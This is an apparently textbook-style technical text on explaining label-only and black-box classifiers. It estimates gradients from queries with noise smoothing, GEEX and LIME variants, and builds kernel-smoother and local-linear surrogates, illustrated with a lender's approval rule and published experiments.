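The ratio of 2 to −1 is the same at every noise scale because the boundary between approval and refusal is a straight line. If the boundary were curved, or if the noise reached several boundaries, the ratio would also depend on σ.

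The length of the gradient depends mostly on the analyst's choice of σ. The gradient is longest, at (0.484, −0.242), when σ is 0.447, equal to the applicant's distance from the boundary. At σ = 0.5 its length is close to that of the gradient of the lender's hidden probability, (0.393, −0.197), but this is a coincidence, since the analyst cannot learn that length from decisions alone.

### Two ways to compute the gradient

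If the model is differentiable and its internals are open, the analyst can average its true gradients over the noisy copies:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + σz)]

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input in 2017, under the name SmoothGrad, to clean up speckled saliency maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual justification, which is that a network's derivative may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so its average over a neighbourhood is more meaningful than its value at one point. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared image explanations and found that averaging over 50 copies, with noise of a tenth of the input range, beat the plain gradient on all six measures reported for both. The largest gain was from 0.360 to 0.557, on a measure where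 integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline scored 0.388.

The other way needs no derivative of f at all. Write the average as an integral over the noisy inputs u = x + σz, which follow a normal distribution centred at x. Moving x shifts the centre of that distribution and leaves f(u) alone, so only the density has to be differentiated. The derivative of a normal density with respect to its centre is the density itself times (u − x)/σ², and u − x is σz. Therefore

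∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz) · z]/σ

The analyst queries the model at each noisy copy, multiplies each output by the noise that produced the copy, averages the products, and divides by the noise scale. Since the noise averages to zero, a feature gets a positive slope only if outputs tend to be higher when the noise raises that feature. The lender's model approves copies with raised income more often than copies with lowered income, so income gets a positive slope.

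The two averages are equal by Stein's identity, which holds for functions without jumps, such as those of bounded steepness. Papers often state this condition too loosely. *Communication-Aware Model Distributed Inference via Latent Representation Compression* (2026), which uses the identity to estimate how a system's accuracy responds to compression, assumes only that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, as do Agarwal and colleagues. The lender's decision rule meets that weaker condition, but the two averages differ. Its true gradient is zero everywhere off the boundary, so SmoothGrad returns (0, 0), while output times noise gives (0.478, −0.239) at σ = 0.5. When a model has jumps, output times noise still gives the gradient of the smoothed model, but averaging true gradients does not.

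### Sampling error

The analyst averages over a finite number of queries, and the error shrinks with the square root of that number, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. For a given number of queries, the error depends on how the analyst combines the answers. The table gives the approximate standard error of the income derivative for the lender's decisions at σ = 0.5, where the true value is 0.478.

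| Estimate | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times noise | 0.150 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| Mirrored pairs | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Output minus its average, times noise | 0.093 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| Least-squares linear fit to the answers | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The plain formula needs more queries than necessary because the output has a constant part. Most copies are approved, so most terms in the average are just noise, which cancels only approximately in a finite sample. Subtracting the average output first removes the constant part. Mirrored sampling also removes it, by querying x + σz and x − σz together and using the difference between the two answers. A linear fit removes both the constant part and the variation that the slopes explain, and here it reaches a given precision with about a fifth of the queries the plain formula needs.

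None of this helps if the noise is too small to reach the boundary. At σ = 0.1, about four noisy copies in a million get refused, so 5,000 queries will almost certainly return 5,000 approvals. The plain formula then has a standard error of about 0.1 after 10,000 queries, which is about 600 times the true derivative. Subtracting the average makes the estimate exactly zero when every query returns an approval.

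Large noise makes the gradient easier to estimate by sampling but makes the explanation worse. With the plain formula, the error relative to the derivative at σ = 2 is a little over half what it is at σ = 0.5. But at σ = 2, 31 per cent of the noisy copies have a negative income. The lender's model may not have been trained on any such applicants, yet its outputs for them still count towards the gradient estimate.

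### GEEX: estimated gradients along a path

A gradient estimated from queries has the same weaknesses as the gradient itself, including saturation. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) therefore uses such estimates in integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input. The method is called GEEX, for gradient-estimation-based explanation.

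The obvious design would choose a number of points on the line and estimate the gradient at each from its own batch of queries. The analyst would then have to decide how to split a fixed budget between more points and larger batches. GEEX avoids the decision by giving every query its own random position t on the line and its own noise z. With x′ as the baseline, the attribution of feature i is

A_i = (x_i − x_i′) · E[f(x′ + t(x − x′) + σz) · z_i]/σ

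where the average runs over both t and z. A single query says almost nothing about the slope at its own position, but neighbouring positions have similar slopes and their errors average out. Cai and Wunder also use mirrored sampling, and they generate the noise once and reuse it for every image.

The proof offered for GEEX's completeness treats the estimate as converging to the model's own gradient, which requires dropping higher-order Taylor terms that do not vanish in general. With a fixed noise scale, the estimate converges to the gradient of the smoothed model, so completeness holds for the smoothed model, whose change in output can differ greatly from the original's. In the lender example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the decision from refusal to approval, a change of 1. With σ = 0.5, GEEX would attribute 0.629 to income and −0.314 to debt, which sum to 0.314, because the smoothed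 decision rises only from 0.5 to 0.814.

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX with 5,000 queries per image on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNet (colour photographs). A small network classified the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each. Inception V3, a large public network, classified the photographs, which have 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels. The noise scale was 1.0 for the small images and 0.3 for the photographs. The baseline was a black image for the small images and a blurred copy of the original for each photograph.

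They scored the attributions by deletion, where a higher score means a larger drop in the model's confidence. One version replaced pixels with their baseline values, and another replaced them with random Gaussian values.

| Method | Access | MNIST, baseline values | Fashion-MNIST, baseline values | ImageNet, baseline values | ImageNet, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Internals | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
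| SmoothGrad | Internals | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient alone | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

RISE, the strongest competing method when pixels were replaced with baseline values, hides random regions of an image and scores each pixel by the resulting outputs. GEEX outperformed it and every other query-only method in all the settings. On the small images, GEEX also scored slightly better than integrated gradients, by between 0.003 and 0.014 across both kinds of replacement. Cai and Wunder attribute this lead to their denser sampling of the path. The smoothing could equally be responsible, since noise with a scale of 1.0 is heavy for these images and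 integrated gradients used none.

GEEX scored lower than integrated gradients on ImageNet because the images have so many features. For a nearly linear model with d features, an estimate from n mirrored pairs has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of roughly 1/√(1 + d/n), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 2,500 pairs, the similarity is 0.87 for an image with 784 pixels and 0.10 for a photograph with 268,203 input values. Cai and Wunder report that GEEX's score approaches that of integrated gradients as the number of queries grows, as this formula would suggest.

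They reduced the problem for photographs by blurring the noise, so that neighbouring pixels move together, and they acknowledge that this violates the assumption of independent noise. If the analyst keeps the formula for independent noise, blurred noise yields a blurred gradient, in which each pixel's slope is mixed with those of its neighbours. This may be acceptable for a picture that a person will look at.

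The ImageNet columns are also a reason not to read too much into a single deletion score. When deletion replaced pixels with baseline values, SmoothGrad and the estimated gradient alone both did worse than random order. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, but a better explanation is that GEEX and integrated gradients multiply each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. This gives them an advantage in the test because they rank highly the pixels it changes most. Saturation does not depend on how the test replaces pixels, yet with random replacement values the score for the same SmoothGrad maps rose from 0.378 to 0.856, and the lead of integrated gradients over SmoothGrad shrank from 0.502 to 0.060.

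### Averaging slopes one feature at a time

GEEX moves all the features at once. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, move them singly. They wanted to explain anomalies in systems such as a building's energy supply, where a commercial model predicts consumption and the people running the building have neither its internals nor its training data. Their method searches for a small correction to the inputs that would make the observed reading plausible, and the search needs a gradient. For each feature i they draw a random step h, compute the slope

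[f(x with h added to feature i) − f(x)]/h

and average over several draws. Ten draws per feature were enough in their experiments.

They also considered output times noise but rejected it because its variance tends to be much larger. For a linear function, the slope formula returns the exact coefficient from a single draw, whatever h is, while output times noise returns the coefficient multiplied by a random number that averages to 1. A local linear fit was about as accurate as averaged slopes, but it was poorly suited to the fast vectorised computation that their repeated search required.

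Idé and Abe designed the formula for models that predict a quantity, where it works well, but it would be a poor choice for a label-only classifier. Applied to the lender's decisions at (1, 1) with steps of scale 0.5, it gives average slopes of 0.223 for income and −0.020 for debt, a ratio of about 11 to −1. The ratio is distorted because income alone has to fall by 0.5 to change the decision, while debt alone has to rise by 1, and steps as large as 1 are rare. Joint noise gives the correct ratio because it crosses the boundary in every direction. For an applicant right at the threshold, even the tiniest step can flip the decision, so dividing by h makes the expected slope infinite.

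### LIME

Another way to estimate gradients from queries is to fit a linear model to the outputs and read off its coefficients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin popularized this in 2016 with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *S-LIME* as follows.

1. Describe the input by a modest number of on/off features. For a photograph, each feature is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a superpixel), and all of them are on in the original.
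2. Switch off random subsets of the features, for example by painting the patches a single colour, and query the model on each altered version.
3. Give each answer the weight exp(−D²/b²), where D is the distance between the altered version and the original and b is the bandwidth.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted answers, allowing only a few non-zero coefficients (six by default). The coefficients are the attribution.

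For tables of numbers, the standard software draws new values for each feature and, by default, sorts them into bins. The linear model's inputs then indicate only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original.

The coefficients describe the model's response around x, but people sometimes want to explain a prediction error instead. Idé and Abe proved that fitting LIME to the model's error gives the same coefficients as fitting it to the prediction, because subtracting the observed value shifts every output by the same constant, which the intercept absorbs. A building manager who uses LIME to explain why last night's prediction was wrong gets the same coefficients whether it was too high or too low.

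### The equivalence of linear fits and SmoothGrad

Agarwal and colleagues showed that a simplified version of LIME, which comes from work on perturbing inputs, estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad, which comes from work on computing derivatives. Their version, C-LIME (for continuous LIME), uses the original features without binning them, draws samples from a normal distribution centred at x, weights them equally, and fits an ordinary linear model with no limit on the number of coefficients.

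Let a be a noisy copy of x with covariance matrix Σ, which for independent noise of scale σ is σ² times the identity matrix. The fit chooses an intercept c and a list of slopes w to minimise the average squared error

E[(f(a) − c − w · a)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[f(a)] − w · x. Doing the same for w, and substituting this value of c, leaves Σw = cov(a, f(a)), where the right-hand side lists the covariance of the output with each feature. So

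w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

The general form of Stein's identity is cov(a, f(a)) = Σ · E[∇f(a)]. Substituting this gives w = E[∇f(a)], which is SmoothGrad. The result is exact at every noise scale, not only in the limit of small neighbourhoods.

With independent noise, the formula for w is equivalent to the output-times-noise formula. Fitted to a very large number of the lender's decisions at σ = 0.5, the linear model has slopes (0.478, −0.239) and takes the value 0.814 at the applicant. As before, the theorem fails for models with jumps, although its statement does not exclude them. For those models, C-LIME still recovers the gradient of the smoothed model and SmoothGrad does not, so querying the model's outputs gives a more useful answer than querying its gradients.

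Agarwal and colleagues used the equivalence to apply guarantees for one method to the other. They state that if the length of the model's gradient never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance r changes either explanation by at most rG/(2σ). This bound is too small, because for the function |x| the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero, while the bound allows only 0.5/σ. They missed a factor of 2 when converting one measure of the distance between distributions into another, and the corrected bound is rG/σ. They are still right that explanations become more stable as the noise scale grows, regardless of the number of features. However, averaging over a wider region also hides real differences between neighbouring inputs.

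They also bounded the number of samples needed to come within ε of the expected explanation with probability 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad it is enough to take

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

where C is a fixed constant. The bound for C-LIME, for outputs between −1 and 1, is

n ≥ C d ln(d/δ)/m², where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ²

The extra factor of d reflects a real difference in information, since each true gradient covers all the features while a query returns a single number. The dependence on ‖x‖, the distance of the input from the origin, looks like an artefact of the proof, because measuring incomes from a different zero point would change ‖x‖ but not the fitted slopes.

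Their experiments needed far fewer samples. They trained small neural networks on three data sets: 1,000 simulated points in two clusters, financial records of 10,503 Polish companies labelled by bankruptcy, and 12,330 visits to online shops labelled by purchase. None had more than 15 features. At σ = 1, the average distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of samples increased, and they agreed closely on all three data sets by about 100 samples. To test stability, they compared the explanation of each input with those of ten close neighbours. The differences approached zero for both methods, but did so sooner for SmoothGrad, which levelled off at around 200 samples.

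Smaller noise made both methods settle faster on the bankruptcy data, although the C-LIME bound requires more samples as σ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains the mismatch. The sampling error of a linear fit depends on how badly a straight line matches the model's outputs, and a small smooth network is nearly linear over short distances. Smaller noise has the opposite effect on the lender's decisions, as the σ = 0.1 case showed. The figure of 100 samples is therefore well supported for smooth models with a dozen or so inputs, but it can't be relied on for photographs, trees or models that return only labels.

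### Where standard LIME departs from the theorem

Each part of LIME that C-LIME leaves out can break the link with the gradient. The effect of the bins is the best understood. In 2020 Garreau and von Luxburg derived formulas for what LIME returns on tables of numbers. Gaudel and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, for a linear model, LIME returns the gradient scaled by a factor that depends on the input, the bandwidth and the sampling. Agarwal and colleagues add that this factor may differ between features. LIME could therefore return the lender's weights of 2 and −1 in a different ratio, even though the lender's model is linear.

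LIME's weighting can make its linear fit fail when the neighbourhood is small, which Gaudel and colleagues call a paradox because one would expect the fit to improve as the neighbourhood shrinks. They ran LIME, with the bins turned off, on a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that classified wines. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. The ranking of the features also changed between a bandwidth of 0.75, which they give as the default, and one of 100. LIME draws its samples without regard to the bandwidth and weights them afterwards. When the bandwidth is small, nearly all the weight falls on the original input, so the fit effectively has only one point, which is not enough to determine a slope.

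Their remedy, s-LIME, draws samples at the desired scale from the start and weights them equally. It also lets a feature be partly off; for example, a patch of a photograph can fade towards black. If the model is differentiable and the number of coefficients is not limited, the result tends to the gradient as the scale shrinks. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes GLIME, which similarly moves the weights into the sampling distribution.

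The evidence for s-LIME is good for smooth models. Some of the models that Gaudel and colleagues explained were simple enough to show which features they used. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, s-LIME found all of those features and LIME found 52 per cent. For a decision tree on the same data, s-LIME found 66 per cent and LIME 65 per cent. The surrogate's fit to the model also improved greatly in some cases. For a deep network on sensor recordings, R² (the share of the model's variation that the linear fit reproduces) rose from 0.10 to 0.73. R² somewhat overstates s-LIME's advantage, because s-LIME can choose a neighbourhood so small that the model is nearly linear within it.

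Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that s-LIME returns zeros for models with jumps once the scale is small enough, and they recommend a wider neighbourhood for such models. Random forests have jumps, so s-LIME would not fix the paper's own wine example at very small scales. The best neighbourhood width can also vary between inputs. For three recordings explained on one deep network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. s-LIME does not work for text, because a word cannot be partly absent.

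The limit on the number of coefficients deliberately departs from the theorem because six numbers are easier to read than sixty. But a zero coefficient may mean only that the feature ranked seventh. Some methods also penalise large coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues showed that adding λ times the sum of squared slopes to the error changes the solution to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where I is the identity matrix. With independent noise, this multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). A penalty of λ = 0.25 halves the lender's slopes at σ = 0.5 and reduces them to 4 per cent of their size at σ = 0.1. An analyst who narrows the neighbourhood without lowering the penalty will therefore see the slopes shrink because of the penalty rather than the model.

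*Regional Explanations* (2026) also objects that the usual sampling ignores dependence between features. Real applicants with high incomes may carry large debts, but the noisy copies combine any income with any debt. C-LIME has the same fault when it adds noise to each feature independently. The theorem allows correlated noise, and because the formula divides by the covariance, the lender's slopes would keep their ratio of 2 to −1.

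### Reporting the uncertainty

Two runs of LIME on the same input can give different coefficients because each draws its own samples. To address this, Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME in 2020, which fits the coefficients by Bayesian regression. The method starts with a broad distribution over possible coefficients and narrows that distribution with each query result. This gives every coefficient an interval, and the analyst can keep querying until the interval is narrow enough. For the lender's income slope at σ = 0.5, a 95 per cent interval from a linear fit would be about 0.478 ± 0.13 after 100 queries and ± 0.04 after 1,000.

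The interval covers only sampling error. An analyst who chose σ = 2 would get an equally valid interval around 0.174, and more queries would not make the two estimates converge. The standard error is also slightly off. The lender's answers contain no randomness, so the regression's residuals come entirely from fitting a straight line to a step. The usual formula assumes noise of constant variance and gives a standard error of 0.018 after 1,000 queries, but the correct value is 0.021.

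### Using fewer queries

Queries may cost money or be subject to a daily limit, and several recent methods try to use them more efficiently. *Informative Perturbation Selection* presents EAGLE, which chooses each new query by how much information it is expected to add. The paper proves an upper bound on the number of queries needed, which grows linearly with the number of features and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. Agarwal and colleagues proved similar rates for plain random sampling, so any saving must come mainly from the constant factors.

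US-LIME, which the EAGLE paper also describes, chooses samples close to both the input and the model's decision boundary. This makes sense for a label-only classifier, because a query far from the boundary nearly always returns the expected label. However, the samples no longer follow a normal distribution around the input, so the equivalence theorem does not apply, and the slopes are not those of the smoothed model unless the analyst corrects for the selection.

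*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports the most striking reduction in samples. On four data sets, its linear explanations, which are anchored at the input being explained, had lower error with 100 samples than LIME's had with 100,000. The paper attributes LIME's error to a constraint that its fits violate, which more samples would not fix. The theoretical guarantee was again far too cautious, requiring about 10¹¹ samples for one data set where 1,000 were enough. The comparison with LIME uses the paper's own measure of error, and an analyst who wants only slopes should expect a smaller improvement. When the noise is symmetric, forcing a linear fit to pass through the model's output at x changes its intercept but not its expected slopes.

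For images, the most effective way to reduce queries is to estimate fewer slopes. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) uses mirrored noise to steer an image generator towards high scores from a black-box scorer. It avoids adding the noise to raw pixels, where the variance can be large, and uses only 16 random directions per estimate. The estimated gradient was less efficient than the exact one where both were available, but it raised scores well above those a reinforcement-learning method reached in the same time.

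An analyst with many inputs to explain may not need a new fit for each. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observed in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that neighbouring inputs often have nearly interchangeable linear explanations where the model is smooth. They generated hundreds of explanations and selected a small subset, often as few as five, that still matched the model for most of the data. Generating the original hundreds still takes queries, so the method saves queries only on later inputs that an existing linear model fits well enough.

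## Kernel smoothers as surrogates for label-only classifiers

The estimates in the previous section need a new batch of queries around every input the analyst wants to explain. A kernel smoother can reuse one set of answers for all inputs. It averages the stored answers with weights that fall with distance, and the average has a gradient everywhere. The Parzen window that Baehrens and colleagues used is one such smoother.

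### From labels to an explanation vector

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take n points x₁, …, x_n and let the classifier label each one. Baehrens and colleagues took the inputs from the training data, but with the classifier's labels in place of the true ones.
2. Estimate the density of each class by placing a Gaussian bump on every point with that label and adding up the bumps. At an input z, the bump on x_i has height k_i = exp(−‖z − x_i‖²/(2σ²)), where ‖z − x_i‖ is the distance between the two and σ is the bandwidth.
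3. Turn the densities into a probability. Let A be the sum of k_i over the points with the same label as z, and B the sum over all other points. The surrogate's probability that z belongs to a different class is q = B/(A + B).
4. Choose the σ for which the surrogate's most probable class matches the classifier's label on as many test inputs as possible.
5. Differentiate q at z.

The third step is Bayes' rule, because A and B are proportional to each class's share of the points multiplied by its density at z. It is also a weighted vote in which nearby points count for more. The fourth step needs inputs not among the stored points because, with a narrow enough bandwidth, each stored point has more weight at its own position than all the others combined. The surrogate then reproduces every stored label, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere.

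Besides the Parzen window, Baehrens and colleagues named logistic regression and Gaussian process classification as possible surrogates. *ACE* (2025) fits a Gaussian process classifier to labels in its search for inputs that would change a decision.

The derivative takes a few lines. Moving z changes the height of one bump at the rate

∇k_i = k_i (x_i − z)/σ²

which points from z towards x_i. Let u be the average position of the points with the same label as z, and v the average position of the others, both weighted by k_i. Adding up the bumps gives ∇A = A(u − z)/σ² and ∇B = B(v − z)/σ². The quotient rule then gives

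∇q = (A∇B − B∇A)/(A + B)² = q(1 − q)(v − u)/σ²

Baehrens and colleagues print the same result as a difference between two products of sums.

The explanation vector therefore points from the centre of the nearby points in the input's own class to the centre of the nearby points in the other classes. For an approved applicant, u is a typical approved applicant in the neighbourhood and v is a typical refused one. If the refused neighbours have lower incomes and larger debts, the vector has a negative entry for income and a positive one for debt. The factor q(1 − q) makes the vector long where the surrogate's probability q is near 1/2 and short where it is near 0 or 1. On the log-odds scale, this factor disappears and the gradient is (v − u)/σ².

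The input z affects the result only through the weights, because z itself cancels out. *Space Partitioning and Regression Mode Seeking via a Mean-Shift-Inspired Algorithm* (Qiao and Shehu, 2021) shows the same cancellation for any kernel smoother with Gaussian weights. The smoother's gradient is a weighted sum of the stored points, with positive and negative weights that sum to zero.

### The slope of a support vector machine's score

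A support vector machine already computes a smooth score, but Baehrens and colleagues pointed out that the score's slope can have the wrong sign far from the data. This is a reason to fit a second model to the machine's labels.

Suppose there is one negative point at −1 and one positive point at +1, and the score is the similarity to +1 minus the similarity to −1, with a Gaussian similarity of width 1. The score rises from the negative point to a peak at about x = 1.2, then falls towards zero. At x = 3 the score is 0.135, so the machine predicts the positive class, but the slope is −0.27. A reader who takes this slope as an explanation might conclude that increasing x makes the input less positive, even though every larger x also gets the positive label.

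The Parzen surrogate uses the same two bumps as the score, but in a ratio instead of a difference. With a bandwidth of 1, its probability of the positive class at x = 3 is 0.998 and its slope is 0.005, which is small but has the right sign. Both bumps shrink as x moves away from the data, but the shrinkage cancels in the ratio.

Converting the score into a probability afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Platt's standard conversion passes the score through an increasing S-shaped curve, which multiplies the slope by a positive number and so cannot change its sign. Johnson, Laparra and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Methods and their derivatives*, noticed that the raw slope is also large in places away from the decision boundary, and passed the score through a hyperbolic tangent to mask those places. The mask is strongest where the score is far from zero. It works inside the data, but where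 the score has faded to nearly zero far from the data, the mask has little effect, just as at the boundary. In the example, it reduces the slope at x = 3 only from −0.27 to −0.26.

Some researchers differentiate the raw score anyway. *Single-Trial Decoding of Scalp EEG under Natural Conditions* does this to map which parts of brain recordings influence a classifier, then sums the squared slopes. Squaring removes the sign, so a reversed slope still adds to the total. Differentiating the raw score is easier to defend for averages over inputs near the training data than for a single unusual input, where the score may have begun to decay.

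### Why matching the labels does not fix the slope

For the two points at −1 and +1, the surrogate's probability of the positive class simplifies to

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x/σ²))

This is exactly the logistic curve, with a steepness of 2/σ² set by the bandwidth. The table gives its values at x = 0.5.

| Bandwidth σ | Probability of the positive class | Slope of the probability | Slope of the log-odds |
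|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99999 | 0.0003 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.393 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.055 | 0.22 |

All three surrogates reproduce both labels and assign the same class as each other to every other input, because the probability passes 0.5 at x = 0 at any bandwidth. If the classifier also switches class at 0, no number of test labels can distinguish between the bandwidths, yet the slope of the probability varies by a factor of more than 1,000. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the dependence on bandwidth. It also changes the order of the surrogates, since the narrowest bandwidth gives the flattest probability but the steepest log-odds.

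Label agreement therefore does not determine the gradient, because it tests where the surrogate crosses from one class to another, while the gradient depends on how fast the surrogate crosses. With one feature, only the gradient's length is uncertain, but with several, its direction can vary too, because the bandwidth determines which points dominate the averages u and v.

### Iris flowers and handwritten digits

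Baehrens and colleagues first tried the method on the iris data, which record petal and sepal length and width for 150 flowers from three species. They treated *Iris versicolor* as one class and combined *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica* into the other. A nearest-neighbour rule with k = 4, trained on 100 flowers, misclassified 4 of the remaining 50. With each feature scaled to unit variance, the best-fitting Parzen window had a bandwidth of 0.26 and an error of 3 per cent.

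Within the combined class, the explanation vectors distinguished setosa from versicolor by its smaller petals and virginica from versicolor by its larger ones. Sepal measurements mattered less. A single global slope for petal size would average these opposite effects and might come out near zero, so the example supports explaining one input at a time.

The second test used a support vector machine that distinguished handwritten twos from eights in 16 × 16 pixel images (256 features), with 100 images for training and 100 for testing. The surrogate, with a bandwidth of 10.25, gave a different label from the support vector machine on 2 per cent of the test images. To display an explanation vector, Baehrens and colleagues added it to the digit in equal steps, without recomputing it between steps, and printed the edited images.

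Many twos came to resemble eights as the missing strokes appeared. One "two" was really a dash included in the data by mistake, and its vector showed which parts to add and which to remove. Eights were harder to convert, and some never became twos. Baehrens and colleagues suggest that these lay deep inside the cluster of eights. The vectors were less distinct on test images than on training images.

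These pictures are weaker evidence about the support vector machine than they seem. According to the formula, each vector for a two is a weighted average of eights minus a weighted average of twos, so adding it to a two will tend to produce an eight even if the machine relies on only a few pixels. The machine also made no errors on the training images, so an analyst could have built the same surrogate from the images and their true labels, without the machine. The iris rule had a training error of 3 per cent, so nearly all of its stored labels were also the true ones. Both experiments show convincingly how the classes differ. To show how a particular classifier uses the features, the surrogate needs labels for inputs whose true labels might differ from the classifier's.

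### Choosing a wider bandwidth

Baehrens and colleagues examined how the bandwidth affects explanations of a support vector machine with two features and a curved boundary. They chose the bandwidth by agreement with the machine's labels, which gave 0.00069 on a plot with sides of length 1. The resulting vectors were sensible at the boundary and zero inside each class. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the vectors inside the classes also pointed towards the other class. At 1.0, the vectors across the whole plot had only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way.

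They recommend a bandwidth such as 0.1 because they consider vectors that lead to the boundary more useful than zeros, though they limit this claim to inputs that are not too far from a boundary. They concede that a surrogate with a narrow bandwidth resembles the classifier most closely, since the classifier's labels are constant within each class.

Widening the kernel is reasonable advice, but it changes what the gradient describes. The narrow surrogate's gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, which for most inputs is nothing. The wider surrogate's gradient gives the general direction of the other class, which is probably what a person refused a loan wants to know. However, Baehrens and colleagues give no rule for how far to widen the kernel. They recognised that 1.0 was too wide because they could see the whole input space in a plot, which is impossible with 256 features.

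Statistical theory supports widening the bandwidth, but by much less than the factor of 145 between 0.00069 and 0.1. Differentiating a noisy average amplifies the noise, so the best bandwidth for a slope is larger than the best one for the function itself. *Data-Driven Uniform Inference for General Continuous Treatment Models via Minimum-Variance Weighting* (2026) uses rates under which, with one input, the ratio of the slope bandwidth to the function bandwidth grows as n^(2/35), which is about 1.5 for 1,000 observations. In an example from *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020), cross-validation chose a bandwidth of 0.21 for a density and 0.26 for its first derivative.

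The gap arises because the theory assumes noisy observations of a smooth function with a true slope at every point. A label-only classifier has no noise, and its true slope is zero almost everywhere. No bandwidth is optimal in the statistical sense, because the estimate has no non-zero slope to approach.

Even for smooth functions, fitting the values well does not guarantee good slopes. *Scalar-on-function local linear regression and beyond* (2019) reports that a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation to estimate the function "fails drastically" for the derivative, especially in larger samples, but that a separate bandwidth chosen by resampling the data gives good results. An analyst can at least compute the vector at several bandwidths. If income outweighs debt at all of them, the ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. If the order changes, the explanation should state the bandwidth,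 because a claim such as "debt matters most" holds only at some bandwidths. A later section covers separate tests of the surrogate's slopes.

### Local linear regression

A wide bandwidth has another drawback, which comes from how the stored points are arranged. Suppose they are the lender's past applicants, and that people who earn more also borrow more. Among the neighbours of the applicant at (1, 1), those with higher incomes tend to be approved and to have larger debts. The centre of the approved neighbours can then lie at a larger debt than the centre of the refused ones, which makes debt appear to help approval.

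Local linear regression corrects for this. Like LIME, it takes its slopes from a weighted linear fit, here to the stored points with the weights k_i. It is closely related to the kernel smoother. Let c be the list of weighted covariances between each feature and the label, and let S be the weighted covariance matrix of the features themselves. Then

kernel smoother: ∇p = c/σ²

local linear fit: slopes = S⁻¹c

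When the stored points are spread evenly around z, S equals σ² times the identity matrix, and the kernel smoother and the linear fit agree. Both then return the gradient of the model smoothed by Gaussian noise, which random queries also estimate. When the points are spread unevenly, the kernel smoother still divides by σ², but the linear fit divides by their actual spread.

The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the lender who publishes only decisions. We assume a very large number of past applicants whose incomes and debts follow a normal distribution. Income and debt each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. The agreement column compares the kernel smoother's decisions with the lender's.

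| Bandwidth σ | Agreement on decisions | Kernel smoother's gradient at (1, 1) | Local linear slopes at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | (0.00003, −0.00001) | (0.00003, −0.00001) |
| 0.25 | 95% | (0.043, −0.009) | (0.077, −0.038) |
| 0.5 | 93% | (0.068, 0.009) | (0.238, −0.119) |
| 1 | 93% | (0.038, 0.014) | (0.339, −0.170) |

At bandwidths of 0.5 and 1, the kernel smoother gives debt the wrong sign. It still agrees with the lender on 93 per cent of applicants, because the lender approves 93 per cent of them and the surrogate approves almost everyone. The local linear slopes keep the lender's ratio of 2 to −1 at every bandwidth. This exact match depends on the normal distribution and the straight boundary, but the local linear correction helps more generally.

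The edges of the data cause a similar problem. Consider a model with output f(x) = x and stored points spread evenly over positive x only. Well inside the data, the kernel smoother's slope is 1, which is correct. At x = 0, all the neighbours lie on one side, and the slope drops to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, however narrow the bandwidth. A local linear fit gives a slope of exactly 1 in both places.

The linear fit is not exact for curved functions, but its error near a boundary shrinks faster as the bandwidth narrows. *Universal local linear kernel estimators in nonparametric regression* (2022) gives the bias in the fitted value near a boundary as proportional to the bandwidth for estimators that average nearby answers, and to the bandwidth squared for local linear ones. *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) adds that kernel smoothers also have a large bias wherever the density of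 the data changes quickly. It also states that at a very large bandwidth the smoother flattens into a constant, while the local linear fit becomes an ordinary linear regression. An analyst who widens the bandwidth, as Baehrens and colleagues advise, therefore has good reason to switch to local linear regression as well.

The linear fit removes much of the bias at a boundary but does not make up for the lack of data beyond it. *Estimates of derivatives of (log) densities and related objects* (2020) studies the slope of a log-density, which the Parzen surrogate estimates for each class before taking the difference. The simplest version of the paper's estimator has eight times as much variance at the boundary as in the interior, if the data are equally dense in both places.

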